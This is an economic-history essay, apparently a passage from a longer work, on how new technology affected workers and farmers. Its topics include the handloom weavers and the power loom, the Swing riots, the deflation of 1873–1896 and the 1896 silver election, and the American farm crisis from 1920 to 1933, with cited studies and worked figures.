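He explains the fall by the different uses people have for cloth. People will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, but will buy a second set, or curtains, only when cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, most of these uses go unmet, so a lower price leads to many new purchases. Once people have nearly all the cloth they want, a further price cut leads them to buy little more. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports also contributed to the decline.

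Bessen's model fits the data closely, but it leaves out new substitutes for cotton. Population and incomes also grew, so lower prices explain only part of the 100-fold increase. The rule applies only to the total number of jobs in an industry, so the people who lose the old jobs may not get the new ones.

### Whether the power loom ruined the weavers

In the usual story, power looms made the handloom weavers poor. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* puts both the spread of the loom and the collapse of weavers' pay between 1800 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson's figures suggest that the loom was still too rare in those years to explain most of the fall:

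| | Power looms | Handloom weavers | Weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | very few | 184,000 | 240 pence |
| 1813–15 | 2,400 | 212,000 | about 165 pence |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 240,000 | 99 pence |
| 1830–33 | 100,000 | 200,000–250,000 | 75 pence |

(The pay for 1813–15 is a rough figure that follows from their average for all cotton workers in 1815.)

The purchasing power of weavers' wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. About half of the fall in money wages came while Britain had only a few thousand power looms. Even the 14,150 looms of 1820 could have replaced only about 23,000 weavers, or roughly a tenth of the trade, assuming each loom matched the speed of a good hand weaver and ran 12 to 14 hours a day, six days a week.

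The trade itself had gained 56,000 weavers since 1806, more than twice that number. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people kept joining even as pay fell. The extra cloth pushed down its price, which hurt weavers most. In Allen's example, a piece of cloth sold for 279 pence and the yarn in it cost about 189, which left 90 pence for the weaver and the merchant's other costs. If the price of cloth fell by 10% and the price of yarn did not, this remainder fell by almost a third.

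War and the peace that followed also contributed to the fall in weavers' pay. Napoleon's blockade of British trade, which began in 1806, hurt exports. When the war ended in 1815, many discharged soldiers needed work, and pay also fell in trades without new machines. Northumberland coal miners earned more than 3 shillings a day in 1813–14 but less than 3 in 1822. Their pay fell much less than the weavers', so the peace can explain only part of the weavers' loss.

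Many handloom weavers kept weaving because they could not find better work. Spinning had already moved into factories, and mills employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820. Mills also preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less. Some weavers could have found better-paid factory work but did not want it. The historian E. P. Thompson, whose work Acemoglu and Johnson draw on, described how weaving families worked together at home, talked and sang at the loom, and chose when to eat. In Thompson's view, a man who entered the mill gave up his independence and became a servant.

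The power loom mattered much more after 1820. By 1833 there were 100,000 power looms, which could make roughly as much cloth as all the hand weavers together, and by the 1840s they had driven the cotton handloom weavers out of business. Without the power loom, the trade might have gone through a long slump instead of ending.

The damage spread to other trades. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) describes how displaced weavers took up stocking knitting and lace making, which were also easy to learn, and pushed down earnings there. Lace-making machines then improved, and the price of lace fell from 100 shillings a square yard at the start of the century to sixpence in the 1850s. The women who had made lace by hand at home lost their work. Conditions for knitters improved only when steam-powered factories replaced the hand-operated frames.

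### Wages in the rest of the economy

British wages as a whole also grew slowly between 1780 and 1840. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% in this period, but real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

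Allen attributes the pause to the demand for capital. New technology made machines and factories very profitable, and profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%. Capitalists saved much of this income and invested it. Once they had built enough factories, wages began to rise along with output. If this is right, income moved away from workers for decades without a collapse in total spending, because capitalists spent much of it on investment.

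Other historians blame the pause on the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which were tariffs on imported grain that kept food expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the pause without them, and he suggests they may have been incidental. But a model can fit the data and still leave out a real cause. Expensive food may be one, since bread and flour took up more than a quarter of a working family's budget.

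Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the pause. With newer data, he finds that output per worker rose by only 15.9% between 1770 and 1820, and real wages by 11.6%. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850. He also finds that labor's share of income did not fall in the first half of the nineteenth century. That share is

labor share = (*w*/*p*) ÷ (*Y*/*L*)

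where *w* is the money wage, *p* the average price of what the country produces, and *Y*/*L* output per worker. Allen had to use the price of what workers bought instead of *p*. British factories made cloth, which was getting cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food, which was not. Employers could therefore pay out the same share of their revenue in wages while workers saw little improvement in their lives.

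Cheap cloth also benefited foreign customers. With a given quantity of exports, Britain could buy 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. The population was also growing much faster than before, at 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that in earlier times this growth would have lowered real wages by about 25%, so even a small rise was a good result.

Some estimates of wage growth are higher still. Gregory Clark puts the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 46.5%, and Humphries and Weisdorf put it at 35%. Their paper, *Unreal wages*, uses the pay of workers hired by the year, because historians who start from daily wages have to guess how many days people worked. But workers with yearly contracts were probably more secure than casual laborers, so their pay may not be representative.

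Slow wage growth until about 1820 is well established, but a large shift of income from labor to capital is not. Pay also differed greatly by occupation. Building laborers' real pay rose steadily, and by the middle of the nineteenth century they earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers.

### Luddites and the Swing riots

From 1811, groups of textile workers broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably mythical leader. The historian Matthew Smith, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, connects the movement with work and community as well as technology. This fits the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began. The knitting frame had existed since 1589, but the knitters were angry at employers who cut their pay and used the frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, however, Luddites attacked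 machines that replaced skilled workers.

The link between machines and unrest is clearer in the Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, occupied farm laborers for much of the winter and provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made a worker about five times as productive. The rioters set fires, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

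In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. This difference could understate the machines' effect on rioting if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if something else encouraged both machines and riots.

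Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers grew more often on light soils than on heavy clay. Parishes with light soil had about twice as many machines as those with heavy soil, and also had more riots in 1830. Before 1830, the two groups of parishes had similar amounts of unrest. It is hard to explain why soil would have begun to affect unrest except through the machines.

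By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more incidents, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number probably overstates the effect of a single machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements that mentioned one, so each recorded machine probably stands for several. The study is therefore strong evidence that the machines caused unrest, but weak evidence of how much unrest each one caused.

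Machines were one cause of the riots, along with the poor harvest of 1830, news of revolutions in France and Belgium, and the spread of rioting from one village to the next. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, probably because laborers near towns could find other work. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which the poor used to keep animals.

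The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities later commuted. In an earlier version of the study (2017), Caprettini and Voth also found that farmers in riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades. They left this result out of the published article, so it deserves less weight.

### What Parliament did, and why Ricardo changed his mind

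Parliament mostly protected machinery and its owners. In 1809 it gave Cartwright £10,000 to compensate him for infringements of his patents, and in 1812 it made breaking stocking frames punishable by death. Until 1824 the law banned workers from uniting to demand higher pay, while the authorities tolerated similar agreements among employers. Fewer than one in ten adult men could vote before 1832. In August 1819, about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform, many of them angry about weavers' pay. Troops broke up the crowd by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

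The weavers repeatedly asked for a minimum wage. The House of Commons rejected minimum-wage bills in 1808 and 1835, although by 1835 its own committee had collected extensive evidence of the weavers' poverty. A weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of basic foods between 1797 and 1804, but only 103 pounds between 1818 and 1825. A royal commission later advised weavers to leave the trade.

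A minimum wage might have helped for some years, while power looms were scarce. But Allen calculates that an extra 30 pence on the price of a piece of cloth was enough to make a much slower power loom profitable, so a high minimum would probably have led manufacturers to adopt the machines sooner. Poor relief, which parishes funded through local taxes, kept many people from starving but also encouraged laborers to stay in villages with too little work. Parliament never seriously tried paying weavers to retrain or move.

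The Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote, and Caprettini and Voth note that the Swing riots helped bring about reform, but most workers still could not vote. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers shared fully in the gains from technology only after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry created new kinds of jobs and workers gained more political and bargaining power. The new jobs and the added power came over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

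In 1819, Ricardo told the Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later, he added a chapter to his *Principles* explaining that he had been wrong. In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and his workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the others produce £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual profit of £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for wages and must dismiss more than half of his workers, although he is no poorer.

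Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. The timing fits, and he sat on a committee that heard evidence about poverty. But nobody has found a statement by him that confirms it. The weavers also suffered from falling cloth prices, which his example doesn't describe. His example is closer to an argument that the economist John Barton put to him in 1817, which he rejected at the time.

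In Ricardo's new argument, workers lose their jobs because the capitalist has less to pay them with, not because customers stop buying, so it was not about a glut either. He thought higher profits could later lead to more saving and more jobs. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because he expected that to drive capital abroad, where it would employ no British workers.

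## Falling prices and farm protest, 1873–1896

Britain opened its ports to foreign grain in 1846, but bread became very cheap only when railways and steamships could bring wheat from the American prairies. From 1873, the price of wheat and most other prices fell for more than twenty years in Europe and America, while output grew. Average incomes rose, yet American farmers came close to electing a president who wanted to raise prices, and Germany and France put high tariffs on grain.

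### How far prices fell

Between 1873 and 1896, wholesale prices fell by nearly half in the United States and Britain and by about 40% in Germany. Part of the American fall came before 1879, while the government was restoring the Civil War paper dollar to its old value in gold. Prices across the whole economy fell more slowly. Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004), in *Good versus Bad Deflation*, put the fall at 1% to 3% a year in most countries, with prices falling faster in the US than in Britain or Germany. At 2% a year, prices would fall by 37% over the 23 years.

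Over the same years, output per head rose by about a third in the US and Germany and by about a quarter in Britain, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates. Populations grew too, so total output in many countries rose by 2% to 3% a year. Prices fell by about 2% a year, so total money spending stayed level or rose slightly. This is roughly what we would expect from supply-driven deflation.

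Severe recessions also occurred in 1873–75, 1884–85 and the early 1890s, and the last brought bank failures in the US, Italy and Australia. People at the time spoke of a "Great Depression", a name historians later gave to the 1930s. Arrighi, in *The Social and Political Economy of Global Turbulence*, points out that production and investment kept growing even in Britain, although profits shrank.

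Economists reconstructed most of these figures long afterwards from patchy records. Our World in Data describes a dispute over whether the US overtook Britain in output per head in the 1870s or only in the early 1900s. If the US was already ahead in the 1870s, its lead then grew more slowly than the older estimates imply.

Errors in the price figures can also make deflation look less harmful than it was. If total spending rises by 1% and prices fall by 1%, output grows by 2%. But if the price index wrongly shows a 3% fall, output will appear to grow by 4%. Kaufmann (2020), in *Is Deflation Costly After All?*, avoided this problem by using American industrial production, which statisticians measure in quantities of goods. On a simple comparison, it grew 2.1 percentage points more slowly in years when nineteenth-century price indexes were falling. After correcting for misclassified years, he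 estimates the difference at between 4.5 and 7.6 points. The higher figure depends on his assumption that two price indexes seldom get the same year wrong. The gap suggests that the bad years within the long deflation were worse than they look in the older figures, but it doesn't measure the harm that deflation did, because recessions also push prices down.

### How the gold standard limited the money supply

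Under the gold standard, a government or central bank promised to exchange its money for a fixed weight of gold. An ounce cost $20.67 in the US and about £4.25 in Britain, so a pound was always worth close to $4.87. People mostly paid with notes and bank deposits, but banks had to keep enough gold to satisfy anyone who asked for it, which limited how much money they could create.

Trade kept prices in different countries roughly in line. If American goods became cheaper than British ones, foreigners bought more of them and paid in gold. American banks could then lend more, and American prices rose again. So no country could choose its own price level for long. Price levels depended on the world's supply of gold and how many goods people wanted to buy with it.

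A simple equation describes the result:

*M* × *V* = *P* × *Y*

Here *M* is the quantity of money, *V* its velocity (how often people spend it in a year), *P* the average price and *Y* the quantity produced. If output grows by 3% a year, money grows by 1% and *V* stays the same, prices fall by about 2% a year.

World gold production hardly grew between 1870 and 1890. Meanwhile Germany, the Scandinavian countries and several others adopted the gold standard and needed gold for their reserves. Banks eased the shortage by creating more deposits for each ounce they held, so the money supply still grew, but not fast enough to keep prices from falling.

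### Cheap production and scarce gold

Production and transport were also getting much cheaper. American steel rails cost about $120 a ton in 1873 and $28 in 1896. Wheat cost 58% more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, but only about 18% more in 1895. O'Rourke's *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913* (1997) found that the price gap between the US and other European countries narrowed less. Sharp's *Wheat, Globalization and Economic History* argues that lower transport costs per mile mainly allowed farming to spread to the American frontier, so the wheat traveled farther. The usual account is that cheaper transport simply brought American and British prices closer together. In both accounts, Europe ended up with a lot more wheat.

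If the money supply had grown as fast as output, other prices could have risen enough to offset the cheaper wheat and steel. The general fall in prices therefore depended on both rapid growth in output and slow growth in money, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Bordo and his coauthors tried to separate the effects of the money supply from those of productive capacity, using yearly data on money, prices and output in the US, Britain and Germany. They concluded that changes in the money supply explained most of the movement in prices, and changes in productive capacity most of the movement in output. When they added the world's gold stock to the calculation, 1% more gold eventually raised prices by 1% and left output unchanged.

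The result for prices partly follows from Bordo and colleagues' assumption that better production methods cannot permanently lower a country's prices, because lower prices attract gold from abroad. This is reasonable for one country, but the world as a whole cannot import gold. If production became cheaper everywhere at once, their method would probably attribute the lasting fall in prices to a shortage of money.

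Their result for output is more informative, because it suggests that slow money growth did little lasting damage. The US was a partial exception. *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold* (2010), by the same economists, added France and found that output in the European countries depended mainly on supply, but that the US had both good and bad deflation.

Individual prices changed by different amounts, which is also evidence that gold was not the only cause. A shortage of money alone should eventually lower all prices by similar percentages. Between 1886 and 1895, American corn prices fell by 54% and wheat prices by 30%, but cotton and tobacco prices fell by only 6%, and hay prices rose by 10%. Good and bad harvests in those particular years caused some of this variation.

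### Tariffs, free trade and butter in Europe

O'Rourke found that cheap grain lowered land rents throughout Europe. It raised real wages in Britain, where most workers lived in towns and bought their bread, but lowered them in other countries, probably because far more people there worked on the land. When grain farming became less profitable, they lost work or had to compete for jobs elsewhere. O'Rourke thinks these differences partly explain why governments chose different policies.

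Britain kept its ports open to foreign grain. The price of wheat fell by more than half, and farmers cut the area planted with wheat from 3.6 million acres in 1874 to 1.4 million in 1895. The number of male farm laborers in England and Wales fell by more than a third between 1871 and 1901. Many moved to the towns, where industry was growing, or emigrated. Landlords and grain farmers took heavy losses, but livestock farmers could buy cheaper feed.

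Germany introduced a tariff of 10 marks a ton on wheat in 1879 and raised it to 50 marks in 1887, about a third of the price of wheat in Britain. By 1894 France had a tariff of 7 francs per 100 kilograms, about half the British price. The tariffs raised land rents, as landowners had hoped, and slowed the decline of grain farming. They also made bread more expensive for workers and feed more expensive for small livestock farmers. When the German government lowered the grain tariff in the early 1890s, landowners organized the Agrarian League to oppose the cut.

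Denmark had exported grain, but it kept its market open to cheap foreign grain and used it as feed to produce butter and bacon instead. Danish farmers founded their first cooperative dairy in 1882 and had about a thousand by 1900. Small farmers who shared a dairy could afford a mechanical cream separator and produce butter of consistent quality. They sold much of it to Britain, where workers were spending less on bread and could afford more butter.

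Denmark's response was probably the most successful of the four, but other countries could not all have copied it. Denmark was small, close to Britain, and already experienced in dairy farming. If Germany and France had also switched from grain to butter, the price of butter would have fallen.

### Why American farmers revolted

American farmers complained that crop prices were falling faster than the prices of the manufactured goods they bought. Later studies mostly found instead that crops held their value against manufactured goods or even gained slightly. But many farmers were in debt, and their payments did not fall with prices.

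Eichengreen, Haines and colleagues (2017), in *Populists at the Polls*, report that the average mortgage rate was 8% in 1890, and that the prices of the crops grown in an average county fell by 22% between 1886 and 1895. Consider a farmer who owes $1,000 at that rate and sells the same quantity of crops in both years. Suppose the prices of everything he buys also fall by 22%:

| | 1886 | 1895, average crops | 1895, only corn |
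|---|---|---|---|
| Crop sales | $500 | $390 | $230 |
| Farm costs | $220 | $172 | $172 |
| Mortgage interest | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Left for the family | $200 | $138 | −$22 |

With average crops, the family has 31% less money, but because goods are cheaper, it can buy only about 11% less than in 1886. A neighbor without a mortgage can buy exactly as much as in 1886. The family's debt, which used to equal two years of crop sales, now equals more than two and a half. A farmer who grows only corn cannot even pay the interest.

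Farmers could grow more to make up for lower prices, but this often meant borrowing for land and machinery. They could also refinance at a lower rate, since mortgages typically ran for five years or somewhat longer. If lenders and borrowers had foreseen the price fall, interest rates should have been low enough to allow for it. Bordo and his coauthors suggest in one place that people largely anticipated the deflation and in another that they largely did not.

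Railroad freight charges made farmers' losses worse. Farmers in Dakota complained that freight took a third of the price of their wheat. If wheat sells for $1 in the city and freight costs 33 cents, the farmer gets 67 cents. If the city price falls by 20% but freight stays the same, he gets 47 cents, 30% less. After drought struck the plains in the late 1880s, some farmers could borrow only against their animals and machinery, often at interest rates of 20% to 36%. In the South, many cotton growers depended for credit on a single local merchant, who also bought their cotton and would not lend against any other crop.

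Some city workers were angry too, because their money wages were falling. Prices fell even faster, so these workers could buy more, but many did not think this made up for the lower wages.

### Silver and the 1896 election

Farmers and silver miners wanted the government to create more money by coining silver. The US had once coined both gold and silver without limit, treating 16 ounces of silver as equal to one of gold. Congress ended unlimited silver coinage in 1873, when silver was worth more on the market than at the mint, so the change had little immediate effect. New mines then made silver cheap, and its supporters began to call the law the "Crime of '73".

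A law of 1878 required the Treasury to buy $2 million to $4 million of silver a month. The Treasury bought only the minimum, and prices kept falling even after a law of 1890 doubled the purchases. Many people feared that the US would run out of gold and have to pay its debts in silver, so they exchanged their dollars for gold. President Grover Cleveland blamed the silver purchases for the financial panic of 1893 and persuaded Congress to end them.

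The farmers' party, the People's Party or Populists, won 8.6% of the presidential vote in 1892. It called for an income tax, an eight-hour working day and government control of the railroads. In 1896 it backed the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, who dropped its more radical demands and campaigned for unlimited silver coinage at the old ratio of 16 ounces of silver to one of gold. By then an ounce of gold bought about 30 ounces of silver. Under Bryan's plan, anyone could have bought 16 ounces of silver for about $11 and had the mint turn it into more than $20. The money supply would have grown quickly, and the US would almost certainly have had to leave the gold standard. Debts would have become easier to repay, but the cost of living would have risen.

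Bryan won 46.7% of the vote and lost to the Republican William McKinley, who supported gold and high tariffs. Eichengreen and colleagues compared counties within the same state, controlling for religion, race, immigration, manufacturing and the 1892 vote. Bryan did better in counties where crop prices had fallen more, mortgage rates were higher, and there was less railroad mileage relative to the county's size. Their measure of crop prices combines each county's crops with national prices, so it could also reflect other differences between counties that grew different products, such as corn and dairy counties.

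Hardship did not always help Bryan. Counties with severe drought in 1895–96 gave him fewer votes, perhaps because farmers there did not think silver coinage would help with drought. Cotton and tobacco growers supported him strongly although their prices had fallen little. They had other grievances, such as merchants' control of credit and a new tobacco trust that had eliminated competing buyers.

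Bryan would have become president with 19,436 more votes in the right states. But Eichengreen and his coauthors estimate that changing the result would have required crop prices to fall by nearly twice as much, or mortgage rates to be about two percentage points higher. These estimates are rough because they hold everything else constant, including how both parties campaigned. The economy was recovering from the panic of 1893, and crop prices began to rise in 1896.

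Bryan was weakest in the cities. He won 12 of the 82 cities with more than 45,000 people, and most of those 12 were in the South. Industrial workers had little reason to want higher food prices, and many believed McKinley's tariffs would protect their jobs. Some employers also warned workers that they would lose their jobs if Bryan won.

### New gold and the end of the price fall

More gold ended the deflation without a change in the monetary system. Gold production rose in the 1890s as miners developed new fields in South Africa, Australia and North America and used cyanide to extract more gold from each ton of ore. Prices rose gradually from 1896 until the First World War, and the campaign for silver faded.

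The new gold was partly good luck and partly a result of the deflation. Mines could sell an ounce for a fixed number of dollars, so mining became more profitable as wages and equipment prices fell. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff has argued that this encouraged the increase in production. The gold standard could therefore correct a shortage of money, but in this case the correction took about twenty years, far too long to help a farmer with a five-year mortgage.

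## American farming from 1920 to 1940

Farm prices kept rising after 1896, and the First World War pushed them much higher. They collapsed in 1920–21, recovered in part, and collapsed again after 1929. By then many farmers were struggling to repay money they had borrowed when prices were high. In the summer of 1933, the federal government paid farmers to plow up cotton and bought millions of pigs to slaughter.

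### How the surplus built up

During the First World War, Europe lost access to Russian grain, and many of its farmers were in the army. Allied governments bought American food, largely with American loans, and the US government guaranteed wheat growers more than $2 a bushel. American farmers plowed up grassland and borrowed to buy more land. The average price of farmland rose by about 70% between 1914 and 1920, and farm mortgage debt grew from $3.2 billion in 1910 to $8.4 billion in 1920.

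In 1920 the loans to Europe stopped and the wheat guarantee ended. European farmers were producing again, and Canada, Argentina and Australia had expanded their harvests. The price of American wheat fell from $2.16 a bushel for the 1919 crop to $1.03 for the 1921 crop, and corn fell from $1.51 to 52 cents.

Engines added to the surplus by replacing horses and mules, which ate a large part of the harvest. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that a grown farm horse needed about three acres of cropland to feed it. Between 1880 and 1920, work animals on farms ate the crops from about 22% of harvested cropland, and those in cities and mines another 5%. The area that fed horses and mules peaked at 93 million acres in 1915 and had fallen to 65 million by 1930, so farmers could use the other 28 million acres to grow crops for people.

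Tractors spread quickly on the plains but hardly at all in much of the South:

| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US farms with a tractor | 3.6% | 13.5% | 23.1% |
| Farms in the northern plains and western Midwest | 8.4% | 26.5% | 44.7% |
| Farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Tractors' share of all farm horsepower | 11% | 40% | 65% |

Early tractors were huge and good mainly for plowing. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could also weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer could do without horses for more of the year. Many buyers expanded their farms to make full use of the machine. In one survey in the Dakotas, 44% of tractor owners had added land, 139 acres on average.

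Olmstead and Rhode think the freed land "almost surely" lowered crop and livestock prices, but don't estimate by how much. The effect was probably modest before 1930, because the 28 million acres were about 8% of harvested cropland and the US population grew by more than a fifth over the same fifteen years. About 12 million of those acres had fed animals in cities and mines, and trucks and cars did more than tractors to replace those animals. The extra land was a problem mainly because foreign demand weakened at the same time.

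### Why farmers kept producing

A manufacturer who expects low prices can close a plant and dismiss the workers, but a farm family has to eat and pay its interest whatever wheat sells for, and it saves little by leaving a field empty. Hausman, Rhode and Wieland (2020) point out in *Farm Product Prices, Redistribution, and the Early U.S. Great Depression* that a lower price gives a farmer a reason to plant less, because each bushel earns less, but also a reason to plant more, because the family is poorer.

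When a farmer went bankrupt, somebody else usually farmed the land, so it stayed in production. The number of people available to work on farms even grew in the Depression. Throughout the 1920s, more people left farms for cities than came back, but from 1930 to 1933 the flow reversed as unemployed city workers moved to the country.

Between 1929 and 1930 the price of wheat fell by 22%, tobacco by 23% and cotton by 31%. Farmers produced 8% more wheat, 7% more tobacco and only 6% less cotton. They had planted some of these crops before prices fell far, but their output stayed high in later years.

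### Land, debt and failing banks

The price of farmland fell by about 30% during the 1920s, and by more in parts of the Midwest. Someone who had bought a $20,000 farm in 1920 with $12,000 of borrowed money would lose the $8,000 he had put in if the farm's price fell by 40%. If he then could not pay the interest, selling the farm would not raise enough to clear his debt.

Rajan and Ramcharan (2015), in *The Anatomy of a Credit Crisis*, studied why the damage was worse in some places than in others. During the boom, land prices rose more where credit was easier to get. Easy credit also made land prices respond more strongly to good news about farming, so people there ended up with more debt. When crop prices fell, land prices in those areas fell further and more banks failed, and both land prices and lending stayed unusually low for decades. Banks tend to open where people expect growth, so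 local optimism may explain part of this pattern.

More than 5,000 American banks failed between 1921 and 1929, most of them small and rural. Many states limited branch banking, so a country bank typically lent to farmers who grew the same few crops in the same county. When the price of wheat fell, most of the bank's borrowers had trouble repaying their loans at the same time. If the bank failed, depositors lost savings and even farmers who were still solvent lost their lender.

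Hausman and colleagues report that lenders foreclosed on 14.7 of every 1,000 farms in 1929, when the rest of the economy was at its peak, up from an average of 3.2 between 1913 and 1920. At the 1929 rate, about one farm in seven would be foreclosed on in a decade. Despite the farm crisis, total spending grew in the 1920s, and industry boomed between 1922 and 1929.

### How falling farm prices reduced spending after 1929

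Prices fell again in 1930, when farmers were even more exposed. Their mortgage debt was 190% of their yearly net income, while home mortgages were 39% of other people's income. Adjusted for consumer prices, farm income fell 25% between 1929 and 1930, while other personal income fell 6%.

Hausman and colleagues tested whether this made the first year of the Depression worse. They used states' monthly records of new car registrations to compare sales in the middle of 1929 and the middle of 1930. Sales fell by 34% nationally. For each additional percentage point of a state's population that lived on farms, they fell by a further 0.32 percentage points. Sales in a state with 50% of its people on farms would therefore fall by about 13 points more than in a state with 10%.

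Sales fell most in states that grew wheat, cotton and other internationally traded crops, whose prices had fallen furthest. Once these crops were accounted for, states that mainly produced goods such as milk and hogs did no worse than others. This supports the view that crop prices caused the difference, because a general weakness in rural areas should have affected dairy states too. Data from 49 Ohio counties mostly fit this pattern, although some of those results disappear when larger counties are given more weight.

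Falling farm prices left other people with more money, but farmers had heavy debts and probably cut their spending by more than others increased theirs. Much of the gain also went to businesses, which were less likely than shoppers to spend it. In 1930, for example, tobacco growers received 23% less, but a pack of cigarettes cost 2% more.

To estimate the national effect, the researchers used a formula that, in simplified notation, is

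change in car sales = β × *f* × *y* × (1 − *r*) × *m*

Here β is the −0.32 from the comparison of states, *f* is the percentage of Americans living on farms (24.8), and *y* adjusts for the lower incomes of farm areas (0.66). The fraction of farmers' lost spending that other people make up for is *r*. The multiplier *m* is the total change in spending that follows from each dollar of initial change, since a shopkeeper who loses customers also spends less. With *r* at 0.5 and *m* at 2, the result is

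−0.32 × 24.8 × 0.66 × 0.5 × 2 ≈ −5.2%

This is about 15% of the 34% fall in car sales. Hausman and colleagues conclude that falling farm prices explain 10% to 30% of the drop in national output in the first year of the Depression, though their own assumptions allow a range of about 5% to 33%. They assume that the effect on cars applies to output as a whole and that businesses spent none of what they gained. On the other hand, they leave out any harm from people expecting further deflation. The national figure is therefore a rough estimate, although the regional pattern is solid evidence.

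### The recovery of farm prices in 1933

In the spring of 1933 the process reversed. The government let the dollar fall against gold, and the dollar prices of internationally traded crops jumped. Industrial production rose by 57% between March and July. Hausman, Rhode and Wieland (2019) found in *Recovery from the Great Depression* that car sales grew faster in the states and counties that gained most from higher crop prices.

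County figures from across the country made it possible to test the role of debt in 1933. Higher crop prices raised car sales more in counties where more farms had mortgages. The 1930 figures covered only 48 states and Washington, D.C., too few to show whether farmers with larger debts cut back more.

Banks were also reopening that spring, and a new president had taken office, so farm prices were not the only reason for the recovery. But those changes affected the whole country, so they would not easily explain why wheat and cotton counties did so much better than their neighbors. Hausman and colleagues estimate that the shift of income to farmers accounted for a substantial part of the growth that spring. They warn that a similar change in monetary policy might do less in a country with fewer indebted farmers.

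### Whether trapped farm workers caused the slump

*Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (2012), by Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues, argues that rising farm productivity was the underlying cause of the Great Depression, and that the financial crisis made it worse.

Their argument depends on whether people can leave farming. Suppose the industry in the earlier example, where the elasticity is 0.25, has 100 farmers who each used to produce one unit and sell it for $1, and each now produces 10% more. If nobody leaves, each farmer earns only 66 cents. If about 7 leave for other work, the remaining 93 produce about 102 units, the price falls to about 91 cents, and each still earns about $1.

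Moving costs money, and farmers have less of it when their incomes fall. *Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises*, the published version of the paper by Stiglitz, Greenwald and colleagues, also combines inelastic demand with the cost of leaving. Farmers who cannot leave buy fewer factory goods. If city wages do not fall, perhaps because employers fear that lower pay would make workers try less hard, factories lay off workers instead. But when people can move freely, the same rise in productivity makes everybody better off.

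This explains well why a glut can keep a whole industry poor, but it doesn't fit the timing of the Depression well. Industrial production peaked in July 1929, while farm prices began to fall fast only in early 1930, so Hausman and colleagues treat the fall in prices as a result of the downturn, which it then made worse. Farmers had also been struggling since 1920, but industry had boomed anyway.

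The economic historian Giovanni Federico studied world supply and demand for farm products and found little overproduction in the 1920s. Peter Temin, another economic historian, thought farming was too small by 1930 to dominate the economy. People were also leaving farms in large numbers until 1930, so those who remained became trapped largely because city jobs disappeared. Even the highest estimate by Hausman and colleagues leaves about two-thirds of the first year's decline to other causes. Trapped labor probably deepened and prolonged the slump, but there is little evidence that it started the slump.

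### Selling the surplus abroad, then storing it

Farm groups spent most of the 1920s asking Congress to raise farm prices. Tariffs did little for wheat growers because the US exported wheat, so the world price set the domestic price. The McNary–Haugen bills aimed to keep the domestic price above the world price. A government corporation would buy the surplus at the higher domestic price, sell it abroad for whatever it brought, and charge farmers a fee to cover the loss.

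Suppose wheat sells for $1 on the world market and the tariff is 42 cents, as it was from 1924. The domestic price could rise to $1.42 before imports came in. If farmers grow 100 bushels and the corporation exports 20 of them, it loses $8.40. A fee of 8.4 cents a bushel covers this, and farmers keep about $1.34 a bushel.

Wheat at $1.34 would have encouraged farmers to plant more and Americans to buy less bread. Exports would have grown, the world price would have fallen, and other countries could have responded with tariffs of their own. President Calvin Coolidge vetoed the bills in 1927 and 1928, partly for these reasons. The plan would have helped farmers at first, at the expense of people who bought food, but it did nothing to limit output.

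President Herbert Hoover tried storing surplus crops instead. The Federal Farm Board, which Congress created in June 1929 with $500 million to spend, lent money to farm cooperatives and then bought wheat and cotton itself. Storage could have worked if prices had fallen for only a year or two. The Board's buying kept American wheat above the world price for some months, but by mid-1931 the Board held more than 250 million bushels, over a quarter of a year's harvest. Traders knew it would eventually have to sell this wheat, which discouraged them from paying more.

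The Board stopped buying in 1931, and wheat fell below 40 cents a bushel. That August it asked cotton growers to plow up every third row, but the request failed. A grower who complied would have lost a third of his crop, while neighbors who kept all of theirs would have gained from the higher price. The Board lost more than $300 million and concluded that buying crops could not support prices unless farmers also produced less.

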